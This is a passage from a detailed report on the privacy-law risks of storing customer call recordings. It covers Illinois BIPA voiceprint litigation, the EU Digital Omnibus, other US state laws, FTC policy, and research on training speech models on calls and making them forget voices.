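The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person concerned, even if another organisation could. A storage contractor with recordings but no customer database could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The argument would have failed for many recordings, since callers give their names and account numbers aloud, but the change could have left contractors with less reason to secure the rest.

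The EDPB and the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions opposed the change, warning that it would invite companies to arrange their business to escape the GDPR, as Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports. The Council dropped it, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* confirms that the October position keeps the existing definition. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), instead asks the EDPB for an opinion on when removing identifying details from data stops a recipient from identifying people.

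The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to develop AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, though people would keep a right to object. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls this a gift to the large American technology companies, and the group argues that it would extend to data collected decades ago. If so, it would also cover old call recordings.

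The change that most directly affects voices is a proposed exception to Article 9. It would let companies process biometric data without explicit consent to verify a person's claimed identity, if the data or the means of checking them are under that person's sole control. The EDPB and its fellow supervisor welcomed the idea. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reports that France objected in April, warning that any company could introduce biometric checks simply because the technology existed. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the October position keeps the exception with added safeguards.

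In the May draft, sole control means that the person decides when and how a company uses the data, and that the company has no technical means of reading them in decrypted form. The data could be stored on the person's device, or on the company's servers, encrypted with a key that only the person holds. A conventional voice login like HMRC's would not qualify, because the organisation keeps the voiceprints and can read them. A bank's app could qualify if it stored the voiceprint on the customer's phone.

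Even then, the bank could have years of the same customer's calls in its archive, in a form its staff can play. The May draft restates the existing definition of biometric data, so under the ICO's reading those recordings would remain ordinary personal data. The bank could satisfy the rule on sole control of the voiceprint and still be able to compute another one from the recordings.

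## When a recording counts as a voiceprint under Illinois and other US law

The Illinois law poses a greater financial risk to a company with a call archive than any other American law, because callers can sue under it themselves and claim at least $1,000 each without proving a loss. It is still disputed whether the law covers a plain recording. Under the GDPR, the strictest rules for voices depend on why a company processes them. Judges applying the Illinois law have instead considered whether the company could identify the speaker, so a company that has never computed a voiceprint might still be liable for holding one. Banks, brokers and insurers are exempt.

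### What the Illinois act requires

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) protects "biometric identifiers", which it lists as retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, according to *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). It also protects "biometric information", meaning any information based on one of these identifiers that a company uses to identify someone. The act does not define "voiceprint". Its list of things that are not biometric identifiers includes photographs, signatures and descriptions of tattoos, but not sound recordings.

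Before a company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy on how long it keeps voiceprints and when it destroys them. It must destroy them by the time it has fulfilled the purpose of collecting them or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell voiceprints or otherwise profit from them. It may disclose them only with consent or in a few exceptional cases, and must protect them at least as well as its other confidential data.

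Suppose a hotel chain uses voiceprints to recognise members of its loyalty scheme when they ring. If a member leaves the scheme in March 2027, the chain must destroy the voiceprint then, because it no longer has a purpose. If the member instead has no contact with the chain after March 2027, the chain has until March 2030 to destroy it.

A written release is hard to obtain over the telephone. A recorded announcement is not written notice, and a caller who stays on the line has not signed anything. Since 2024 the act has accepted electronic signatures, so the chain could text callers a link to the notice and ask them to sign on their phones. Members might sign once when they join, but someone calling about lost property probably wouldn't.

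### The cases on plain recordings

In Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), a customer sued over a voice assistant that took drive-through orders, citing a patent that described how the technology analysed speech. A federal judge in Illinois ruled that a company may break the law by collecting a voiceprint that "merely could be used to identify a plaintiff", even if the company never uses it that way. McDonald's had asked for dismissal before either side had produced evidence, so the ruling only allowed the consent claim to continue. The judge called the inference that McDonald's had collected voiceprints reasonable but "far from proven".

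In the longest dispute, Natalie Delgado of Illinois sued Meta in August 2023 on behalf of everyone in the state whose voice data it had collected. Delgado had dictated messages, sent voice messages and made calls through Facebook and Messenger. Delgado did not allege that Meta had ever identified anyone by voice. Meta replied that it had only recorded Delgado's voice, and that a recording alone is not a voiceprint.

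In February 2024 Judge Susan Illston let the claims against Meta about consent and the retention policy go ahead. Meta owned a patent on recognising users by voiceprint, and its privacy notice told users that it might collect "voice recordings which may be used to identify you". Illston considered these more than "mere" recordings, so she did not need to decide whether a plain recording could be a voiceprint. Meta's terms of service chose California law, but Illston applied the Illinois act anyway, because California has no equivalent and Illinois residents would have lost the act's protection. A company therefore probably can't avoid the act by choosing another state's law in its general terms.

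Illston dismissed the claim that Meta had failed to protect the data. The complaint relied on Meta's admissions that it was a target for attackers, and included nothing about how Meta stored voices. People whose calls were left on an open web server, as the Swedish health line's were, could support this part of a claim much more easily if their recordings counted as voiceprints.

Later in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided Zellmer v. Meta. A man who did not use Facebook sued because Meta had computed "face signatures" from photographs that his friends uploaded. The court accepted that the act applies to data that could identify a person, even if the company never uses the data that way. But Meta won because the evidence showed that these face signatures couldn't identify anyone.

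After that ruling, each side in the Delgado case needed evidence about what Meta's technology could do with voices. Meta had answered questions only about technology it had "set up" for Illinois users of Facebook and Messenger. In January 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that limit in its disclosure order in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, and required Meta to describe what its technology could do, whether or not Meta had applied it to those users.

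Meta then asked Illston to decide the case without a trial, and she refused. *Meta Fights Uphill To Nix BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* (Atkins, 2026) reported on 15 May 2026 that she was "inclined" to refuse. MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that she made the decision in May and unsealed it on 25 June, so it dates from the second half of May.

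In the central passage, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg quotes, Illston wrote that Meta need not have used Delgado's voice data to identify her, because "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate how likely two records are to belong to the same person. Illston therefore found a factual dispute for a trial to resolve. She also rejected Meta's argument that nobody has a voiceprint until they enrol by submitting a sample of their voice under their name.

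Another court had already refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Amazon's Alexa in which one plaintiff had never signed up for Alexa's voice recognition, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. Amazon had called her a "total stranger" whom it could not possibly identify by voice.

In June 2026 Meta asked for permission to appeal against Illston's decision immediately. MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (23 July 2026) reports that Illston refused because the Ninth Circuit had already set the legal standard in Zellmer. Meta will ordinarily have to wait for a final judgment to appeal. It hasn't been found liable, and a jury could still decide that Meta was unable to identify Delgado by voice.

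### Meta's argument and how far the test reaches

MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) summarises Meta's request to have the Ninth Circuit decide whether a recording becomes a voiceprint simply because a company has the technical ability to convert it into an entirely different type of data, which could identify the speaker in combination with the company's other data. Meta thinks it does not, and the argument has some force. Anybody can download software that computes a speaker embedding from a recording. If that ability were enough, every company with a voicemail system would hold voiceprints, and "voiceprint" would mean no more than "recording". The act also treats a photograph as different from a scan of face geometry, although software can produce the scan from the photograph.

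The wording of the act also helps Delgado. Illinois legislators required actual use in the definition of biometric information, with the words "used to identify an individual", but not in the list of biometric identifiers. They also put photographs, but not recordings, on the list of exclusions.

Illston's decision is probably narrower than Meta fears. The order left open when voice data stop being a "mere voice recording" and become a voiceprint, and it relied on evidence about Meta's own systems rather than on what anyone could download. Meta won in Zellmer because the judges examined how its face signatures worked. A company that records calls but has no speaker-recognition software therefore has a good defence, though nobody has yet tested it at trial.

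A company is in a weaker position if its telephone system includes voice recognition, even if it never switched the feature on. In the disclosure dispute, Illston refused to let Meta answer only for technology it had set up, and a court might treat a feature that needs only a change of settings the same way. The UK regulator's example of the recorded meeting depends on the employer using recognition software, but under the Illinois cases, having the software might be enough.

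Nearly every call archive stores a customer number or telephone number with each recording, and Barnes & Thornburg warn companies that linking a recording to an account may be enough to create a voiceprint. This cautious advice is probably too broad, because a customer number identifies the caller without using the voice. *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes a dispute over whether Meta's voice-processing systems and account data could identify users by their voices. But if a company has software that computes voice embeddings, it can use customer numbers to match the embeddings to names and so build a system that recognizes callers by voice.

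The test that Illston applied reflects the risk of cloning better than the GDPR's does, because it doesn't depend on what the company intends. But it still tests whether a speaker can be recognized, and it depends on the company's tools, whereas a thief who copied the archive would use their own software.

### The John Hancock calls

Only one of the leading cases concerned an ordinary call centre. Customers in Illinois rang John Hancock, a financial company in Massachusetts, about their retirement accounts, and sued in 2019 over voiceprints. According to Bibas (2024), in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*, AT&T passed the calls to Amazon's call-centre service, which ran on servers in Northern Virginia. At some points in a call, steps John Hancock had chosen prompted Pindrop, a Georgia company, to listen in and check the caller. For a time, Pindrop used the sound of callers' voices to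 do this. It then returned a risk score between 1 and 100, which John Hancock's employees saw. The score contained no audio or voiceprint.

Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Amazon for two reasons. First, the Illinois act applies only to conduct that occurs "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The callers were there, but Amazon, Pindrop and John Hancock did their work elsewhere. Second, Amazon never obtained a voiceprint. Its service could recognise words but not individual voices, and any voiceprints would have been Pindrop's.

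The second reason suggests that handling the sound of a call does not by itself violate the act. But Bibas did not address whether Amazon could have made voiceprints from the calls, so his ruling does not contradict Illston's. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the result on 12 May 2026, within weeks of Illston's decision. *Third Circuit affirms dismissal of BIPA claims against Amazon and Pindrop* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the court ruled for Amazon because of where the conduct took place.

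For a company outside Illinois, the location of its servers and contractors may decide whether the Illinois act applies. An Illinois company that records and stores its calls in the state cannot use location as a defence. Location doesn't protect callers, because a thief can copy an unsecured folder as easily in Virginia as in Chicago.

Amazon still faces a case in an Illinois state court, where some of the callers also sued. Bibas refused to block that case, as Biometric Update's *Amazon can’t block BIPA voice biometrics case even though federal case failed* reports. Federal courts often reject claims about a missing retention policy because they find no injury to the person suing. Illinois courts allow more people to sue, so companies are more likely to face such claims there.

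### The exemption for financial institutions

BIPA does not apply to a financial institution, or an affiliate of one, that is subject to the privacy rules of the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Lopez and Hasan (2026) explain in *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* that the federal definition of a financial institution covers lending, insurance, securities dealing, financial advice, and any activity the Federal Reserve has found to be closely related to banking.

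This broad definition has helped some unexpected defendants, such as Northwestern University, which is exempt because it lends money to students. But in 2020 a court refused to exempt Pathfinder, a software company that ran a fingerprint system for another firm's employees, because Pathfinder described itself as a leader in entertainment software.

In 2026 two appeals courts extended the exemption to contractors that check callers' voices for financial firms. The Third Circuit did so for Pindrop in the John Hancock case, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, followed on 28 August in Cisneros v. Nuance. Nuance Communications supplied the system that let customers of the stockbroker Charles Schwab confirm their identity by voice over the telephone. Norma Cisneros, a Schwab customer, sued only Nuance because Schwab was plainly exempt.

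In an opinion that appears in full in LAW.co's *Norma Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), Judge Frank Easterbrook concludes that Nuance is exempt from BIPA "to the extent that it authenticates the identity of Schwab's customers" in financial transactions. BIPA's exemption for financial institutions uses the federal definition, which includes any business whose activity the Federal Reserve has found to be closely related to banking. A Federal Reserve regulation puts checking the identity of people who carry out transactions in that category.

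Those last words limit the ruling. If Nuance verified callers' identities for a hotel chain, it could not rely on this reasoning without a further argument. The ruling also does not clearly cover a contractor that only records a bank's calls, because recording someone does not confirm who they are. Jenner & Block (2026), the firm that represented Nuance, describes the exemption as covering vendors whose authentication work is closely tied to a financial institution's operations.

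Easterbrook also doubted that a leak of Nuance's data could hurt anyone. As far as the judges could see, the data could confirm a caller's identity but not imitate the caller's voice. Easterbrook called such systems "inherently secure", though the decision did not depend on that remark. The remark is mostly right about voiceprints, since most cloning models could not use them, but it would be wrong about call recordings and about enrolment audio, which Amazon's Voice ID also stored.

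Meta is trying to widen the exemption further. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta, sued over photographs, told an Illinois federal judge that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. If courts accept that argument, any large company could avoid the act by owning a small payments business.

BIPA does not cover information that a provider captures from a patient in a health care setting, or information for treatment under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. This exclusion would probably apply to a nurse advice line, but it may not apply to companies on the edge of medicine. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses online, after a lower court had accepted the health care defence. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption* notes that an Illinois state court had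 already refused to treat the online shop as a health care setting.

### Which companies have to choose between keeping and destroying

Most US rules that require firms to keep call recordings apply to financial institutions, which BIPA exempts. These include stockbrokers, futures brokers, the insurers behind Medicare plans, and probably debt collectors, since the Federal Reserve's list of activities close to banking includes collecting overdue accounts. BIPA's deletion deadline doesn't apply to these firms, so they can keep recordings for as long as their regulators require.

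Telemarketers that sell ordinary goods are not exempt from BIPA. Suppose a company sells someone in Illinois a magazine subscription by telephone in January 2027, relying on spoken consent, and never deals with that customer again. The Federal Trade Commission's rule requires it to keep the audio of the consent until January 2032. If the recording counted as a voiceprint, BIPA would require the company to destroy it by January 2030 at the latest. Federal law generally prevails when a company cannot obey both, so the company would presumably keep the consent and could defend doing so. That defence would not cover the rest of the call, which the federal rule does not require it to keep.

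Retailers, airlines, hotels and telecoms companies mostly record calls by choice. They are the companies most exposed to BIPA, but they have no duty to keep the audio, so they can avoid the conflict by deleting it. A company that records calls because it believes the law requires it should check that the law applies to it.

### What a breach costs

A person who wins under BIPA can recover $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Until 2024, Illinois courts treated each collection as a separate breach, so a customer who had called 20 times could have 20 claims. That year the legislature amended the act to allow one recovery per person.

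Suppose a company has 50,000 callers in Illinois who each called 20 times, and a court treats every recording as a voiceprint that the company collected without a release.

| | One recovery per person | One recovery per call, before the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent breach, $1,000 | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Reckless or intentional breach, $5,000 | $250 million | $5 billion |

The amendment did not state clearly whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided in Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad that it does, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein, the court reasoned that the amendment changes only what a person can recover, not what a company must do. The firm adds that the Illinois Supreme Court has the last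 say on Illinois law and has not ruled on the point. A company sued before the amendment therefore can't yet entirely dismiss the right-hand column.

Companies usually settle for much less than either column. Lytx, which makes cameras that watch drivers for signs of distraction, agreed to pay $4.25 million to settle with a class that lawyers estimated at about 85,000 people, or $50 each before fees. At that rate, the company in the example would pay $2.5 million. Incode, which checks selfies against identity documents, agreed to a $4 million fund from which each claimant could expect between $65 and $240. Among larger companies, TikTok's parent paid $92 million and Google paid $100 million. These cases mainly involved faces, and a claim over plain call recordings would be weaker than most of them, so $50 million is an upper limit for negligence rather than an estimate of the likely payment.

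A company can reduce this liability by recording fewer people. Recording fewer calls from each person no longer helps much, since one recording is enough for one recovery. If the company stops recording customers who ring only once, for example to ask about opening hours, those customers don't add to its liability.

### Texas, Washington, Colorado and California

Other states protect voiceprints too, but few let callers sue. Texas's Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act lists voiceprints, also without defining them, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties can still be large. Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024, which Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) describes as the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained at that time. The Texas act generally requires companies to destroy identifiers within a year after the purpose for collecting them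 ends, and it exempts voiceprint data held by financial institutions.

Washington has two laws that treat voice recordings differently. Its 2017 biometric law lists voiceprints as biometric identifiers but excludes audio recordings and any data generated from them. Its My Health My Data Act of 2023 treats biometric data as health data, and defines biometric data to include voice recordings from which software can extract a template for identifying someone. Read literally, the act covers almost any recorded call with a few seconds of speech, whatever the subject, although it exempts data already subject to federal financial privacy law.

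An amendment to Colorado's privacy act took effect in July 2025. Under the amended act, an audio recording is not biometric data unless someone uses it for identification, which is close to the European approach.

| Law | Covers a plain recording? | Latest deletion | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA | Disputed | Purpose fulfilled, or 3 years after last interaction | The person recorded |
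| Texas | Unclear | Generally 1 year after the purpose ends | Attorney general |
| Washington, 2017 | No | When no longer reasonably necessary | Attorney general |
| Washington, 2023 | Yes, if a template can be extracted | On the person's request | The person recorded, attorney general |
| Colorado | Only if used for identification | Purpose fulfilled, or 2 years after last interaction, or sooner if no longer needed | Attorney general, district attorneys |

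Illston noted in 2024 that California's general privacy act lets individuals sue only after a security breach. A company that holds Californians' calls therefore faces little risk of private lawsuits under that act while the archive is secure. *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, September 2026) reports that a judge dismissed another voiceprint case against Meta because the man who sued had authorised the use of his voice data.

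### The Federal Trade Commission's policy statement

The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices across the United States, issued a policy statement on biometric information in May 2023. Its definition is broader than Illinois's because it covers recordings of a person's voice, as well as data derived from them, if they could reasonably be used to identify the person. A call archive linked to customer accounts clearly falls within this definition, whether or not the recordings count as voiceprints.

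The statement sets no retention period and does not require a written release. It lists conduct that the commission may treat as unfair, including collecting biometric information secretly, failing to assess foreseeable harm before collecting it, ignoring known risks, and failing to check the practices of contractors who receive it. Several of the companies whose archives leaked would have struggled to show that they had checked their contractors. The statement also warns that criminals could use biometric information to fake voice recordings and impersonate people, so an American company would have difficulty arguing that cloning was unforeseeable.

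A policy statement, unlike a rule, only explains how the FTC interprets its existing power over unfair practices, and a later commission can interpret that power differently. The FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company's conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. It also has no authority over banks, whose own regulators supervise how they protect customer data.

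## Whether recordings may be used to train speech models

A company that keeps call recordings for a regulator might also want to use them to train speech models. The law on this is unsettled. A federal court in Illinois has let a telephone contractor do it without asking callers, courts in California have been less permissive, and the first large lawsuits over voices in training data are at an early stage. For cloning risk, the extra copy of the recordings made for training matters more than the trained model.

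### Why developers want telephone calls

A model that reads text aloud can learn from audiobooks, but a full-duplex model, which holds a conversation, has to listen while it speaks. According to *ConversationalVoice* (2026), training data for full-duplex models should preserve the words, the speakers' identities, the changes of turn, the silences and the overlapping speech. A call recorded with customer and agent on separate tracks has all of this, in the accents of the company's customers.

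Conversation recordings with each speaker on a separate track are scarce. Large public collections of speech mostly put everybody on one track, as Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) explain in *DuplexChat*. As a substitute, they used software to separate the two voices in podcasts, producing 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese. According to *Constructing Dynamic Conversations with Neural Back-channel Generation and Voice-line Scheduling* (2026), the scarcity leads to models that take turns believably but talk incoherently.

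Researchers have long relied on the Fisher corpus of 2004 for real telephone conversations. It holds more than 16,000 English calls, about 2,000 hours, with each speaker on a separate channel, according to *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling* (2022), which trained an early conversational model on it. The callers were study participants paired at random (*Okay, But Please Don't Stop Talking*), not customers calling a company.

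*Moshi* (2024) describes how the French laboratory Kyutai used Fisher to build the conversational model Moshi. Kyutai first trained the model on seven million hours of ordinary audio. It then imitated two-track recordings by using software to identify who was speaking when and move one speaker to a separate track. In these imitations, nobody interrupted, and whoever was not speaking made no sound. Kyutai therefore trained the model on Fisher next, for 10,000 batches of 40 minutes, or about 6,700 hours, just over three passes through the corpus. A final stage of training on synthetic conversations gave Moshi its manner as an assistant and its own fixed voice.

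Telephone quality did not prevent Kyutai from using the Fisher calls. Kyutai's model card, *moshika pytorch bf16*, notes that the calls had 8,000 samples per second and that Kyutai used software to raise the rate to 24,000.

A company that records a million five-minute calls a year gathers as much speech in about nine days as the whole Fisher corpus holds. Its calls may also be better for training an assistant, because they consist almost entirely of questions and answers. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Fisher for training, but describes its calls as close to a chat between equals and adds a second collection with more questions and answers.

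### Who might train on an archive

The company could train an automated agent on its own calls, or hire a supplier to do it. Phonely, which sells such agents, writes in *Alma vs GPT-5.6 vs GPT-4.1* that it built its model on more than ten million real phone conversations. The model only composes the replies, and separate software speaks them. According to Plushcap's *Coval launches the first self-improving agents powered by Phonely's new Alma model*, Phonely and its partner promise to use each client's data only to improve that client's own model. That promise seems hard to reconcile with training on the ten million conversations, unless Phonely obtained them on different terms.

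Contractors are better placed to train speech models than any single company because many clients' calls pass through their systems. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that Google, sued in California over its call-centre AI, argued that it could train on the calls only with its business customers' permission. Even under that arrangement, nobody asks the caller for permission. RingCentral, an American telephone provider, gives itself more latitude by including "improving" its services among its purposes for processing data. A client could easily agree to that without thinking of model training.

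Callers usually hear only that the company may record the call for training, which most people probably take to mean training staff. ASAPP, a contractor that handled customer conversations for the airline JetBlue, used this ambiguity in its defence when a Californian sued. According to Bloomberg Law's *ASAPP Inc Shakes Off Privacy Lawsuit Over JetBlue Customer Calls* (2025), ASAPP argued that he knew the call could be used for training purposes. He dropped the case in August 2025, so the argument remains untested.

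### Neon, which paid for calls

AI companies have also bought call recordings from Neon, an app launched in September 2025 that paid Americans to record their phone calls. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls between Neon users and up to $30 a day for calls to anyone else, according to BusinessGhana's *Neon the No 2 social app on the Apple App Store*. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) reports that Neon's terms covered "developing, training, testing, and improving" AI models.

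At the 30 cents a minute that Neon paid its users, a million five-minute calls would cost $1.5 million. What AI companies paid Neon is not public, but this estimate suggests why a struggling company might consider selling its archive. Unlike Neon's users, the company's customers would not have agreed to the sale.

Within days of the launch, reporters from TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could reach other people's recordings, transcripts and telephone numbers, and Neon took the service offline (Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered*). Most of the files held only the Neon user's side of the call, according to iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn't Just Selling Your Data*. That spared the people they had rung, but it also meant that each file was a recording of one known person with nobody else to cut out. Neon was paying for calls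 again by March 2026, when Aiello (2026) described it in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?*

### Lisota and the wiretap laws

Megan Lisota sued Heartland Dental and RingCentral under the federal Wiretap Act over calls she made to her dental clinic over two years to book appointments. Heartland, the clinic's service company, had hired RingCentral, whose software transcribes and summarises calls and analyses the caller's tone. The Act forbids intercepting calls but exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business.

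On 13 January 2026, Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* that the exemption applied. Lisota had argued that refining RingCentral's algorithms for other customers had nothing to do with connecting her call. Jenkins reasoned that RingCentral sells an AI telephone service, so training on call data is at least "incidental" to providing it. She distinguished the case from earlier ones in which companies had scanned private messages to sell advertising.

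Lisota filed a revised complaint in February, alleging that the AI tools were an optional extra and that RingCentral trained its own models on patients' calls (JD Supra, *When AI Answers the Phone*, 2026). Jenkins dismissed it on 24 July, this time without leave to amend (Becker's, *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*).

The ruling helps telephone providers that train on calls, and their clients, but it concerns only interception under one federal act. The judge did not have to decide whether training needs consent under a biometric or data protection law. The reasoning also depends on RingCentral using the calls for its own communications service, so it would not obviously protect a provider that sold them to an unrelated AI developer.

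California's wiretap law is stricter, and there a supplier's freedom to use the calls counts against the supplier. In February 2025, a federal judge let a case against Google proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whatever its contracts allowed. Google had argued that it was merely a tool, like a tape recorder, in its business customers' hands. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, another federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim against a company whose AI assistant answers restaurants' telephones. In August 2026, a third let claims against the meeting transcription company Otter.ai go forward, including one over the collection of biometric voice data (Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026)). All three rulings were early, and none found a company liable. A company with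 Californian callers should still forbid its supplier in writing to train on the calls, though the Google case suggests that a written limit may not be enough on its own.

### The May 2026 suits over voices in training data

In May 2026 a group of Illinois broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine companies for training speech models on their voices. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The plaintiffs rely mainly on Illinois's biometric privacy act, BIPA, which requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint.

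The complaint in *Marin v. Meta Platforms* (Loevy & Loevy, 2026) contends that the voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of Meta's models, not stored in a database from which Meta could delete them. It asks the court to order Meta to destroy those models or retrain them without the plaintiffs' data.

*Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that the companies filed their motions in late July. Both argue that the plaintiffs have no facts showing that anyone used their voices. Google adds that it trains on licensed YouTube content and that nothing in the complaint shows it extracting voiceprints. The plaintiffs concede that the companies have never disclosed where their training audio came from.

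A customer suing over a call archive could answer that objection more easily, because the company's own records show who called and when. The customer would still have to show that training involves collecting a voiceprint. That would probably be easier with a model like ZONOS2, whose speaker embeddings look much like voiceprints, than with one like VALL-E, which uses the clip itself.

### Europe, and the Alexa recordings

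In the EU, the GDPR's purpose limitation is the main obstacle. A company that recorded calls to settle disputes has to show that training a model is compatible with that purpose, or find a new legal basis and tell its customers. A regulator might fine a company that does neither, as one fined Budapest Bank for secretly scoring callers' moods.

American regulators have acted against retention instead. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and of keeping transcripts after parents had asked it to delete their children's data. Amazon wanted the recordings partly to improve its speech recognition, and the commission noted that they were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults. Amazon paid $25 million, and the settlement bars it from creating or improving any product with voice data that customers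 have asked it to delete.

The children's privacy law behind much of that case doesn't protect adult callers. But the commission also accused Amazon of deceiving users about deletion, and a company that promises to delete calls but keeps them for training could face the same charge. On the same day, the commission settled with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera subsidiary, which had to delete the videos it had unlawfully reviewed and the models and algorithms derived from them.

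### What remains after the archive is deleted

To train on calls, a developer copies them out of the archive, usually to different storage and often to a different company. Deleting a call from the archive doesn't delete the copy unless someone has linked the two deletions. The copy would be at least as useful to a thief as the original, because developers separate the speakers and remove noise. A company that allows training therefore needs a list of which calls it copied and where they went, and any contractor holding copies has to delete them on the same dates as the company.

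The model contains no playable recordings, but it could still expose a speaker in two ways, and the evidence on them is uneven.

Training a speech model on customer recordings could put those customers at risk if the model then cloned them better than it clones strangers. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* tested this by training a model on 50,000 hours of audiobooks, then retraining it from scratch without the recordings of ten of the readers. Given a clip of one of the ten, the first model produced clones with an average similarity of 0.708, compared with 0.687 for the second. Leaving a customer out of the training data therefore does very little to protect that customer's voice.

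A speech model can also produce a training speaker's voice, or the words of a real call, without being given a clip. Language models sometimes reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data, and a speech model would be most likely to imitate an agent who speaks in thousands of recorded calls. Few measurements exist for speech models, so a company cannot assume that this never happens.

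### Making a model forget a voice

Retraining a model without a person's recordings hardly helps, so researchers have tried to train models not to clone particular voices. The best method in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* uses the fact that the model generates a random voice when it has text but no clip. The researchers had the original model read a sentence in such a voice. They then trained a copy to produce that result whenever it received a clip of someone whose voice it should not clone, while continuing to train it normally on everyone else.

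Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, protect a person's voice without retraining the model. They average the model's internal activity over clips from 30 other people, find the direction in which its activity for the protected person differs from that average, and remove most or all of that difference as the model generates speech. The table gives the similarity between clones and real speakers before and after each method.

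| Test | Method | Speakers to forget | Other speakers | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mimic My Voice* | Retrain without them | 0.708 → 0.687 | 0.649 → 0.643 | Full retraining |
| *Do Not Mimic My Voice* | Train towards random voices | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 | Some |
| Lee and colleagues | Same method on another model | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 | 430 hours on two graphics cards |
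| Lee and colleagues | Steer during generation | 0.657 → 0.477 | Unchanged | None |

The random-voice method did far worse when Lee and colleagues repeated it on a different model. They had a rival method to promote, but they used the original researchers' code. The gap is large enough to doubt that the first result carries over easily to other models. Their own method also worked on people outside the training data, reducing similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, though the speech contained more wrong words. That score is still well above what two different people usually get, so some of these clones might pass a voice check.

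Neither method would do much for the customers in a leaked archive. Both were tested on about ten people at a time, but an archive may hold recordings of hundreds of thousands. The operator needs a sample of each voice to block it, so people who want protection have to provide another recording. The block also works only in the operator's copy of the model, so a thief can download a different model or an unblocked copy of the same one. Forgetting is useful mainly to a company that offers cloning as a service and wants to honour requests not to be cloned.

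### What a company gains, and whether it needs the voices

Companies have reasons to learn from their calls. Phonely reports that its model avoided needless thanks in 93.5% of replies, against 42.5% for OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, at about a sixth of the price per word processed. This is the vendor's own test of a small point of manners, but callers would notice the difference. Modulate, which sells conversation analysis, says its software covers hundreds of millions of conversations and spots possible fraud and unhappy customers, according to GamesBeat's *Modulate unveils Ensemble Listening Model for better AI voice recognition*.

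Many of these gains don't require keeping anyone's voice. A model that only composes replies can learn from transcripts with names and account numbers removed. For models that speak, synthetic conversations can replace some of the real ones, and Kyutai used 20,000 hours of them. But synthetic dialogue tends to lack the small murmurs listeners make to show attention. Speaker anonymisation, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words, could fill part of that gap.

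The strongest reason to keep the real audio is to train software that detects cloned callers. It needs examples of how genuine customers sound over a telephone line, and anonymised recordings are unsuitable because their voices are synthetic. A company could reasonably keep a modest sample for this purpose, from customers who have agreed to it, with the same security and deletion dates as the archive.

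## Recording less and deleting sooner

A company can often delete most of its call recordings without breaking any retention mandate. But one remaining call is enough to clone a customer's voice, so a company should judge a deletion schedule by how many different people still have a recording in the archive, rather than by how many files it deletes.

### Choosing what to record and for how long

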